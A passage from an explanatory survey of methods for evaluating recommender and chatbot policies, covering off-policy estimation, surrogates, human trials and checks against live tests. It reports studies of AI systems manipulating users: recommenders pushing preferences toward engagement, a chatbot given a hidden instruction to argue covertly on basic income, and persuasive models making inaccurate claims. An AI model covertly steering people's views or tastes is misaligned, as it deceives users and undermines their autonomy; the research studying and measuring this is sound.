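The same clicks would imply different preferences under a different choice model. Carroll and colleagues regard assuming some choice model as close to unavoidable, because it seems too hard to learn from choices alone both how people choose and how their preferences change. Even with the right choice model, several beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. They found that this ambiguity caused no problems in their experiments, where the form of the network's output made sensible answers more likely.

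Once trained, the network can simulate a policy that no one has deployed:

1. Give the network a user's real history and obtain a distribution over her preferences now.
2. Let the new policy draw up the next list.
3. Draw a choice from that list according to the network's prediction.
4. Add the list and the simulated choice to her history, and repeat.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of what the user will want at each later step. The old recommender may already have changed the people in the log, so a variant of the method uses a second network to estimate what they wanted at the start. A third network then simulates how their preferences would have developed if the new policy had served them from the beginning. The same method could in principle work for a chatbot, with a model that predicts the user's next message.

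Step 4 soon produces histories unlike any in the training data, so the network has to generalise. The invented feed's log contains almost no readers who see mostly sensational stories, yet the network would have to learn about such readers from that log. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will help with this problem, because services usually accumulate them under many different policies.

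### Safe shifts

Predicting that users' preferences will change does not settle whether the change is bad. Tastes change all the time, and a good recommender may introduce someone to music that she comes to love. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the difficulty that a person may judge the same event differently before and after an AI system changes what she values. It shows that existing alignment methods can reward systems for questionable influence in such settings.

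Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of preference change that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. This way they don't have to define a bad change. The crudest safe shift is no change at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the standard. A second is the "natural" shift, which is how her preferences would have developed if she had seen everything on offer and been free to form her own tastes. Since nobody can collect data on such a user, they substitute one who receives random recommendations.

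To measure a departure, they take the items the user chose under the new policy and ask how much she would have valued them with the safe preferences. In their simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposites. Suppose a recommender moves a user from 130° to 270° and then serves her items at 270°. Engagement data would contain only the items' value by her present preferences, which is 1 each. By her initial preferences, each is worth cos 140°, or about −0.77.

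The measure is cautious by design and penalises some harmless changes along with the harmful ones. Used alone, the first standard would favour a system that kept people's tastes from changing. Carroll and colleagues therefore score the chosen items by users' current, initial and natural preferences, and add the three scores. They use the sum to judge policies and, in some runs, to train them.

### The test on simulated users

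Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking it requires knowing what users want. Preferences are represented as angles on a circle, and the users start at around 130°. They gradually adopt the preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, based on an exaggerated impression of what it has recently shown them. They are drawn to two regions, around 80° and 270°, because users there choose more predictably and so engage more. Under random recommendations, most users drift towards 80°. Engagement is highest at 270°, so a recommender can increase it by pushing users there instead.

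The log held 10,000 histories of 10 steps each. In half of them the recommender behaved almost like the random one, and in the other half it picked lists that mostly featured one type of content. The network's only inputs were the lists and the choices. The researchers trained several recommenders, including a short-sighted one that maximised engagement at the next step and a long-horizon one that maximised it over the whole interaction. The true scores below come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

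| Policy | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy would win a comparison of engagement because it moved users to 270°, where they chose things they would not have wanted at the outset. Training on the sum of the three scores, which acts as a penalty for unsafe shifts, removed most of this effect. It also reduced engagement by 30 per cent relative to the unpenalised policy, to below even the short-sighted policy's level. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is large enough that a company would notice it.

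An operator with only a log would have to compute these scores with the learned network. The network gave the unpenalised long-horizon policy 8.91, against a true 6.33, and the penalised one 14.87, against 16.05. It ranked the two correctly but scored the unpenalised, manipulative policy too high. For that policy, it predicted engagement of 5.58 (true value 7.49), a value of 1.28 by initial preferences (true value −0.08) and a value of 2.05 by natural preferences (true value −1.09). It underestimated how far the policy would move people, which is the error an operator has most reason to fear.

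In a harder version, the recommenders also trained in the learned simulation and never interacted with the "real" users. The unpenalised policy had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36, while the penalised policy had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The network again separated the manipulative policy from the safer one by a wide margin, although it reversed the order of the two penalised policies, whose true scores are close. This is decent evidence that such a model could flag manipulative policies, but much weaker evidence that its estimated scores are reliable.

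The method also worked when the choice model was moderately wrong. The researchers altered how consistently users were assumed to choose in different parts of the circle, and the network still inferred preferences almost as well as an ideal calculation that used the true rules of change. Larger errors in the choice model worsened both the inferred preferences and the network's predictions of choices. An operator could detect the worse predictions in real data by testing the network on histories kept out of training.

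No real people took part in this study. The researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they warn that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take far more data, and more varied data, to learn. In the network, a preference is just whatever drives the user's next choice, so someone who keeps clicking on stories she wishes she could ignore would appear to want them.

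### Forecasting value while the system changes

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) proposes OPEN, a method that forecasts only how much reward a policy will earn, so it needs no model of users or their hidden preferences. The paper distinguishes passive change, which has outside causes, from active change, which results from the system's own past actions. Readers of a news feed might become more interested in politics because of an election, which is passive change, or because the feed kept showing them political stories, which is active change. When both occur together, the change is hybrid.

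Their example is a robot that does one job a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the job sooner and earns 10, but it wears out the motors and so lowers later rewards for both. Suppose each day of running lowers both rewards by 1 per cent. A robot that always runs will earn less than 8 a day after 23 days, and by day 48 it will have earned less in total than one that always walked. Yet on any given day, running earns a quarter more than walking. An analyst who treats the decline as passive, caused by age or weather, will keep recommending running and so make the damage worse.

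Suppose the robot's log comes from a policy that chose by coin toss each morning, and the analyst wants to know how well a robot that always walks would do. OPEN addresses two counterfactual questions about each logged day.

The first question is how much the target policy would have earned each day, given the robot's condition that day. Standard importance weighting gives one estimate per day. The estimates for walking fall over time because the robot was running half the time, which wore it out. Extending that trend into the future would be a mistake, since a robot that only walks will not wear out.

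The second question is therefore how the target policy's earnings would have changed from one day to the next if that policy had been used on the first day. OPEN estimates this by weighting again. The target policy always walks, and the coin flip chose walking with probability 0.5, so a day of walking has a weight of 2 and a day of running has a weight of 0. Only the changes after a day of walking count, and there was no decline after those days. If the target policy always ran, only the changes after a day of running would count, and the forecast would fall by 1 per cent a day.

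In symbols, let Vᵢ be the target policy's value in period i, V̂ᵢ the weighted estimate of it, and wᵢ the product of the importance weights for all the actions in that period. Chandak and colleagues prove that, for a given condition of the system in period i,

E[Vᵢ₊₁, if the target policy runs in period i] = E₀[wᵢ V̂ᵢ₊₁],

where E₀ is an average over what the logging policies might have done. The weight wᵢ corrects for the way the old policy changed the system, and the weights inside V̂ᵢ₊₁ correct for the actions it took afterwards.

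The last step is to fit a curve that predicts each period's value from the one before, and then run it forward. Ordinary regression does this badly because its inputs are noisy estimates, and noise in the inputs flattens the fitted relationship. If the noise is as large as the signal, the fitted slope is, by a standard calculation, half the true slope, and the forecast shrinks towards zero. OPEN first predicts the current estimate from earlier ones, which removes much of the noise, and then uses that prediction to forecast the next period. This works because the error in one period's estimate is uncorrelated with the estimates from earlier periods.

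All of this assumes that the system changes according to a fixed rule. For example, a given amount of running must always do the same kind of damage. The policy's recent performance must also be enough to predict what comes next. OPEN also needs full support, as any weighted estimate does.

The researchers tested OPEN on four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, a diabetic patient whose metabolism fluctuates, and an air ambulance service in which both demand and the condition of the aircraft change. Each log contained 2,000 episodes, which the methods used to forecast the target policy's rewards over the next 200. The researchers ran every method 30 times at each of several speeds of change. Self-normalised weighting, which ignores change, became more biased as the speed increased. A method designed for passive change did better, and OPEN usually did better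 still. In the robot simulation, where the log came mostly from walking and the target policy ran more, OPEN correctly predicted that the decline would become steeper once the new policy took over. When nothing was changing, self-normalised weighting did best. At high speeds of change, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely.

OPEN looks suited to readers who gradually tire of sensational stories, since their falling click rate would show up in the log. It is less suited to sudden change. Chandak and colleagues, who developed OPEN, give the example of a motor that deteriorates internally with no effect on performance until it breaks. A reader might likewise click as usual for months while growing to dislike the feed, and then delete the app. OPEN gives a single forecast with no margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings "would be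 irresponsible". It also forecasts rewards, so if the feed is making readers crave what it shows them, a correct forecast will be high and won't reveal the manipulation.

Forecasts of this kind are also harder to make for dates further ahead. Many simpler methods account for change by giving recent data more weight, and *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that these methods become heavily biased when the target date is far in the future.

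### Predicting later outcomes from early signals

Operators often care about one outcome, such as whether people still use the service in a few months, and don't need to predict every step leading to it. The usual approach is to predict that outcome from early signals, called surrogates. An analyst learns from past users how clicks, likes and visits in the first weeks relate to later use, runs the new policy for a short time, and forecasts later use from the early signals.

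The conversion is valid under the surrogacy assumption, which Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, write as

r ⊥ a | x, s.

Here s stands for the short-term signals and r for the long-term reward. Once we know the context and the signals, the action must give no further information about the reward. This means a recommendation must affect the long-term reward only through signals that the service has measured.

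Clickbait violates this assumption. Suppose that readers of the invented feed return the following month with probability 0.5 if they clicked on a calm report or an opinion piece, 0.2 if they clicked on a sensational story and regretted it, and 0.3 if they clicked on nothing. Under the logging policy, 31.7 per cent return. An analyst who uses clicks as the surrogate, without recording what people clicked on, will find that 44.8 per cent of those who clicked came back, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't. The target policy raises the click rate from 0.116 to 0.164, so the analyst predicts that the return rate will rise to 32.4 per cent, when it will actually fall to 29.7 per cent.

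The record in practice is better than the example might suggest. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 live tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 test groups in all. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict a measure averaged over 63 days, and could train the predictor on ordinary logs of the same members' behaviour before the test. The conclusions matched those from the full 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. This rate slightly overstates how well the method works, because most differences were not statistically significant either way and the first 14 days are part of the 63. Of the changes they would have launched based on the 14-day data, 79 per cent also merited launch on the full data. These made up 65 per cent of all the changes that merited launch on the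 full data. None of the changes they would have launched based on the 14-day data proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experience from a workshop of 26 experts representing 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. But in two of the known exceptions, both of the kind that worries critics of recommenders, a two-week surrogate would have given the wrong sign for the long-run effect. In the first, Facebook switched off some of the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. In the second, YouTube lowered the ranking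 of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

Saito and colleagues designed their method, LOPE, for cases where surrogacy fails. An analyst could already avoid the assumption by applying IPS or the doubly robust estimator to an old log that records the long-term reward. But long-term rewards are noisy, because so much else happens to people in the meantime, and large importance weights multiply the noise. LOPE splits the expected reward into a surrogate effect, which the early signals can explain, and an action effect, which they cannot:

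q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s).

Surrogacy is the special case in which h is zero. LOPE handles g by weighting and h with a fitted model, ĥ:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ w(xᵢ, sᵢ)(rᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + ĥ(xᵢ, π) ].

The last term is the model's average prediction under the target policy. The formula looks like the doubly robust estimator, except that the weight w(x, s) compares how often the two policies produce a signal rather than how often they take an action. In the feed, a click has a weight of 0.164/0.116, or 1.41, and the absence of a click has a weight of 0.95. These weights vary far less than the action weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 6. An analyst who cannot calculate them directly can average the action weights over the actions that might have led to each signal. Among logged clicks, about 52 per cent were on the calm report, 31 per cent on the opinion piece and 17 per cent on the sensational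 story. The average is therefore 0.52 × 1/3 + 0.31 × 2/3 + 0.17 × 6, which is again 1.41 when the shares are not rounded.

LOPE is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if ĥ gets the differences between actions right for people with the same signals. The second condition can hold even if ĥ is wrong about the general level of the reward. In the feed, ĥ only has to predict that a click on a sensational story leads to a probability of return 0.3 lower than a click on anything else. LOPE then gives the correct 29.7 per cent, with a standard error over 10,000 rows of about half a percentage point, compared with a full point for IPS. If ĥ captures only half of the difference, the estimate is 31.1 per cent, which is too high but still correctly implies that fewer readers would return than under the current policy.

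The synthetic tests used 30 possible actions and a moderate violation of surrogacy. With 200 rows of data, LOPE's mean squared error was 36 per cent lower than the doubly robust estimator's. With 1,000 rows, it was 71 per cent lower than the pure surrogate method's. Unlike the surrogate method, LOPE did not get worse as the violation grew. But with very noisy rewards, it was no longer clearly better than the surrogate method.

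Saito and colleagues also tested LOPE on real users. In May 2023 a music streaming service ran three recommendation policies for three weeks on about four million randomly chosen users. The researchers used an older log and the streams, clicks, likes and dislikes from the first week to predict streams in the third, then compared the predictions with the actual results. LOPE was the most accurate for all three policies. The other methods' squared errors were 9 to 21 per cent larger, so their typical errors were only 4 to 10 per cent larger. The improvement is modest, and three weeks is a short period for testing long-term predictions. LOPE can run on an old log alone, but in this test it also used data from the first week of the new policies, so people had already been exposed to them.

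The method assumes that the relationship between actions, signals and rewards is the same in the old log as it will be under the new policy. Saito and colleagues mention that this assumption can fail when the seasons change, since people like different songs at different times of year. It can also fail when recommendations influence users. The formulas treat the long-term reward as the result of a single recommendation, but someone who uses a new feed for a month receives many. The invented log would show how often readers return after one sensational story in a mostly calm feed, which may not predict how they would react to a mostly sensational one. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) extends the approach to policies that act repeatedly, and also combines an old log with a short run of the new policy.

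Surrogates learned from logs without randomisation are less reliable still. People with a lot of free time click more this week and also return more next year, so the log will exaggerate how much extra use an extra click brings. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers compared the measured long-term effects with estimates from a range of non-experimental methods, including some with elaborate statistical controls. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop's participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but that requires a large and varied collection of long-running experiments, which few platforms have.

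## The case for new human trials

Weighting and modelling both use old records to estimate what a policy would do to people who have never encountered it. Researchers who prefer new trials think these methods are weakest when the policy works by influencing people. A log of randomised choices is an experiment on single actions, so it can show whether one sensational story attracts more clicks than one calm report. A trial randomly assigns each participant to one policy for weeks, so its result includes effects that build up over that time without anyone having to model them.

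If 1,000 readers of the invented feed took part in a trial of the target policy, about 78 would see a sensational story on each of their first five visits. The existing log contains almost no such histories.

In a trial, researchers can also test a tactic that no earlier system has used, and they can ask people what they believe or want before and after. Two trials published in 2026 did both.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

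Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the same chatbot for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every person, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and 632 of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

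If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 95 per cent interval for the covert argument is −1.6 to 3.7, so its true effect on votes could be zero. A finer scale made from three questions only just detected a small shift.

A usage log would have contained all the conversations, so an analyst could have found that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of them and that 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. But the log would not have measured anyone's opinion. It would also have given a misleading picture of how users felt about the chatbot, because the covertly persuaded group sent about as many messages as the others. In the questionnaires, this group was more likely to call the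 chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations.

The researchers also tested what people's earlier conversations could predict. They took each person's conversations from the first four weeks, had the chatbot answer them again under the persuasive instruction, and counted how often it raised the subject. This count predicted fairly well who would encounter the argument. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. But the count did not help predict who would change their mind, since the effect was no larger among people with higher counts.

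Old conversations poorly predicted how often the chatbot would raise basic income in the trial. When the researchers tested the final instructions on 100 opening messages from the first four weeks, the chatbot raised basic income in 30 per cent of conversations when arguing for it and 23 per cent when arguing against. The figure in the trial was 3.4 per cent. The earlier rates may have been higher because participants had spent those weeks on paid tasks such as researching economic data. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

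*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Logs contain evidence about the first step. For the second, an analyst might use the effect of the open conversation, 0.36 standard deviations. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so the predicted effect would be 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, but the measured effect was 0.034. A passing remark about basic income is evidently much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to it.

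A human trial could have been just as misleading if it had tested the wrong thing. Before the launch, the researchers randomly assigned other volunteers to a single conversation, either about basic income with one of the service's two AI models or about something unrelated. The conversations about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. As estimates of the models' effects in daily use, these figures would have been wrong by a factor of more than fifteen. This supports randomly assigning people to the whole policy, including the conversations in which basic income never comes up.

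### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

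Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points in the experiments with the public and the debaters.

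The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching.

A company that judged its chatbot by a usual measure of engagement, such as conversation length, would have missed the difference in persuasiveness between the fast and slow versions of the AI. Their conversations were almost the same length, 6.5 and 6.4 turns, but the fast version moved opinion by 4.2 points more. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slow version in only 4.7 turns.

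An analyst who read the transcripts could have done better by counting checkable claims. The fast AI made about 37 per conversation and the slow one about 12, and across 13 experimental conditions the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. But researchers had to measure people's opinions in a trial to discover this relationship. They can now look for the same pattern in ordinary logs, bearing in mind that it comes from conversations on a set topic that averaged about 15 minutes.

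The outcome in the last experiment was a donation, which an ordinary log could record. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Nobody could have predicted the AI's effect from the firm's records of canvassers talking to donors, because those records contain none of the AI's messages.

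Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again and measured outcomes that a log of the original conversations would not have contained. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

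### What trials cost and what they miss

Trials on this scale take a lot of work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled. Payments for conversations alone could have reached about $100,000 over the eight weeks. Even so, the trial was barely large enough for the effect it found. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 5,600 people at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in a two-sided test. This trial ended with 2,566.

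A trial of one model is weak evidence about its successor, so its results may not stay useful for long. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that some were more persuasive than others, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. Researchers also disagree about which tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles made AI much more persuasive and another in which personalisation made little difference.

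Trials can also mislead the people who agree to take part. In the tests against expert persuaders, some of the models made far more inaccurate claims than the humans did. Participants could hardly tell, since the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that it had lied was only 0.05. Consent may also weaken the persuasive effect, because the voters knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on their guard.

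Trial length is also a problem. Eight weeks is long for an academic trial but short for a product that people use for years. Facebook's experiment with its quality rules, for example, gave opposite results after a month and after two years. The voter study's researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the initial effect was so small, so they have no evidence about whether the covert effect faded or grew.

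A more basic objection to the live tests that companies run all the time is that most of them count clicks or time spent, so a policy can win by manipulating people. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark that shows how this could happen. Before any recommendations, the program shows each simulated user every item on its own and records how likely she is to click on it. The items she is most likely to click on are her initial favourites. Recommenders then serve the same users, and the benchmark measures how often the users click, what share of their clicks go to initial favourites, and how far their list of favourites has changed.

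In one test, a neural network trained on a games company's logs simulated the users. The researchers compared several recommenders, including one that ranked items by initial preference and one that learned by trial and error to maximise clicks. Two others were versions of BERT4Rec, a model that predicts clicks from a user's history, and both were trained on data collected by the click-maximising recommender.

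| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial preference | 0.438 | 1.00 | 0.650 |
| BERT4Rec, ignoring recent clicks | 0.457 | 0.69 | 0.756 |
| BERT4Rec, using recent clicks | 0.495 | 0.61 | 0.769 |
| Maximises clicks | 0.552 | 0.57 | 0.774 |

In a live test scored on clicks, the last of these would win, with 26 per cent more clicks than the first. The score would not show that 43 per cent of those clicks went to things the users had not initially favoured.

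The benchmark is limited as evidence about real people because its users are simulated and it counts any change in preferences, even a welcome one, as manipulation if it increases clicks or revenue. The preference shift was also large (0.650) even under the recommender that ranked by initial preference. Still, the example shows that randomising users does not make a test safe if clicks are the only outcome measured. Supporters of trials can reply that the problem is the choice of outcome, and that a questionnaire would correct it, as it did in the trial of X's feed.

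Even in a randomised trial, one group's behaviour can also affect what the other group sees. Suppose both versions of the invented feed learn from all readers' clicks. Readers who get the target policy click on many sensational stories, so the ordinary feed starts showing more of them too. If it moves halfway towards the target policy, its click rate rises from 0.116 to 0.140, and the target policy's measured advantage drops from 0.048 to 0.024. The comparison group would also receive part of any influence the trial was meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues found that recommenders generally became more manipulative when more of their training data came from a manipulative recommender. An operator can prevent this by training each version only on its own group's data, but each then has less data to learn from.

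### Using logs to make a small trial go further

The middle course is to run a trial but use recorded data so that it needs fewer people or less time. The simplest way is to record what participants were like beforehand. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had up to six earlier measurements of each voter's opinion on basic income and adjusted for them in the analysis. Their estimate of the covert effect had a standard error of 0.018. By a rough calculation, it would have been about twice as large without the adjustment, so using the earlier answers improved precision about as much as quadrupling the number of participants would have.

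If the trial compares two policies with known probabilities, the overlap between them can also help. The ordinary analysis of a live test subtracts one group's average reward from the other's. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when both policies would have shown the same item anyway, the response adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. The remedy is to pool the two groups and treat the whole test as a single log. If a share p of users gets the new policy π and the rest get the old policy π′, the logging policy is the mixture

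π₀(a | x) = p π(a | x) + (1 − p) π′(a | x),

and the weight of each reward is the same as for estimating a difference from a single log:

[π(a | x) − π′(a | x)] / π₀(a | x).

An item that both policies show equally often has a weight of zero. The mixture includes every action that either policy takes, so it always has full support. If the policies never choose the same action, the weights reproduce the ordinary comparison. Jeunen proves that, once a suitable constant is subtracted from the rewards, the variance is never higher than in the ordinary analysis, and is lower whenever the policies share some actions and the responses to those actions vary. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) derive the same weights differently in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*.

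With 10,000 visits under each policy, the ordinary analysis of the invented feed estimates the target policy's advantage with a standard error of 0.0049. Weighting by overlap reduces this to 0.0030. For the milder change to proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, weighting reduces the standard error from 0.0046 to 0.0009. The ordinary analysis would need about 28 times as many visits to match that precision.

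Simulations show the same pattern. With ten possible actions and two groups of equal size, Sakhi and colleagues reduced the variance about 19-fold for the closest pair of policies, 2.8-fold for a pair further apart and only 1.1-fold for the most distant pair. Unequal groups sometimes work better. Jeunen simulated a cautious policy, which chose one safe action 95 per cent of the time, against an exploratory policy that spread half its choices evenly over 100 actions. Giving the exploratory policy about 81 per cent of the traffic reduced the variance by 18 per cent compared with an even split. But if the exploratory policy might be harmful, this split also exposes more people to the harm.

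The saving depends on the assumption that a given item gets the same response in both groups, because the weights treat a response as equally informative whichever group it came from. Researchers cannot assume this in a trial of influence. In the milder change, both policies show the opinion piece 30 per cent of the time, so it gets no weight. If weeks of extra sensational stories had put readers off opinion pieces, the ordinary analysis would include the drop in clicks, but the weighted one would leave it out.

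Sakhi and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each user's whole history up to the reward, a method that remains valid when people change. But even similar policies rarely produce the same long history. Suppose readers of the invented feed answer a questionnaire, and their answers are equally noisy whatever they have seen. With an even split between the target and logging policies, overlap would remove about 71 per cent of the variance if the questionnaire came after one visit, 20 per cent after six visits and less than 3 per cent after twenty. Overlap therefore greatly reduces the number of people needed for trials of immediate engagement, but trials of gradual influence still need about as many as before.

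Old records can shorten such a trial even when they can't make it smaller. If the new policy takes actions that the log lacks, operators can run it briefly and use people's early reactions as surrogates for their later behaviour, relying on the long histories of earlier users to estimate how the two are related. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* combines data in this way. The success of two-week forecasts in the Netflix tests suggests that this could save a lot of time.

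Suppose the operator of the invented feed wants to try AI-written summaries, which have never appeared in it, and 25 per cent of the people in a two-week trial click on them. The log shows that readers return the following month with probability 0.5 after a click they were happy with, 0.2 after one they regretted and 0.3 after no click. If nobody regrets clicking on a summary, 35 per cent of readers should return, compared with 31.7 per cent at present. If everybody who clicks regrets it, only 27.5 per cent should return. Clicks alone don't show how many people regretted them, but the operator can ask during the trial. If half of those who clicked regretted it, the forecast is 31.3 per cent, slightly worse than the current feed. The operator has this forecast after two weeks, without waiting another month to see who returns. It assumes that regretting a summary drives readers away as much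 as regretting a sensational story does.

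## How closely log-based estimates have matched live tests

The most direct check on a log-based estimate is to run the same policy live and compare the results, as several companies have done. An early comparison at Yahoo was made under easy conditions, with about 20 possible actions, uniformly random choices and tens of millions of visits. Agreement has been less consistent where there were more actions or less randomisation.

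### Yahoo's front page

In November 2009, Li and colleagues divided visitors into groups by browser cookie ID. For ten days, one group saw a randomly chosen article in the main slot, which produced the log of about 40 million events. A second group saw whichever of the 20 or so available articles had the highest estimated click rate, with estimates updated every five minutes. The researchers then scored the second group's sequence of winning articles by replay on the random group's log.

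The click rates from replay were very close to the live ones, for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole policy on each day. The error also shrank at about the predicted rate as the number of matching rows grew. These results held even though the site violated some of the theory's assumptions. The set of available articles changed over time, and business rules that the log didn't record sometimes constrained the live choices.

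The comparison had to be corrected for repeated views. A winning article usually kept its place for a while, so people in the live group saw it on visit after visit and probably became less likely to click on it. People in the random group usually saw a different article each time. Suppose a reader clicks on an article with probability 0.10 when she first sees it and never afterwards. If she sees it on four visits in a row, her live click rate is 0.025 per visit, but replay would estimate about 0.10. To remove this discrepancy, the researchers counted consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one view. The close agreement is in clicks per view counted this way, and replay would probably have overstated clicks per visit.

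Li and colleagues also tested three programs that kept learning. A general program estimated each article's click rate across all visitors, a segmented one estimated it separately for 18 groups defined by age and gender, and a personalised one predicted clicks from each visitor's characteristics. Business rules changed the live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day, so they did not compare replay and live rates directly. For each program and day, they divided the replay click rate by the live rate, then checked whether the ratio was the same across programs.

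Over 16 days in May 2009, the ratios between replay's estimates and the live click rates for the general and segmented programs lay close to a line with a slope of 1.019. Over 18 days in 2010, the slope for the general and personalised programs was 1.113. If such a line passes through the origin, a slope of 1 means that when replay overstates one program's click rate by 20 per cent, it overstates the other's by the same percentage and still ranks them correctly. With a slope of 1.113, the two ratios typically differ by about 11 per cent, so replay could misrank programs whose click rates are closer than that. Neither slope is evidence that the estimated click rates were accurate, because the slope would still be 1 if replay had doubled every rate on every day.

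### Rankings, playlists and songs

At Criteo, an online advertising company, an action is a ranked list of products, and the number of possible lists is enormous. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) revisited 39 live tests covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. For each test, they estimated how much the new policy would change clicks, using only the log from the group that had the old policy, which included the propensities. They then compared this estimate with the change measured in the live test.

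The weights were so large that unclipped estimates would never have led to a decision. Clipping did not solve the problem. In one test meant to detect a change of 1 per cent, the limit on the weights had to be below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias. The researchers set it at 100 and tried several ways of compensating for the lost weight.

| Estimator, with weights limited to 100 | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
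|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Self-normalised over the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups of similar contexts | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Adjusted for each context separately | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipping without compensation did so badly because a new policy is usually an attempt to choose good actions more often, and these are the actions whose weights exceed the limit. Gilotte and colleagues also show how normalising over the whole log can go wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of customers are registered and earn the company 10 units each under the old policy, while everyone else earns it 1. The new policy raises the figure for registered customers to 12 and changes nothing for the others, so its value is 2.1 against 1.9. If clipping removes 30 per cent of the weight for registered customers, the normalised estimate is

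(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8,

and the better policy looks worse. Adjusting each group separately gives 2.1.

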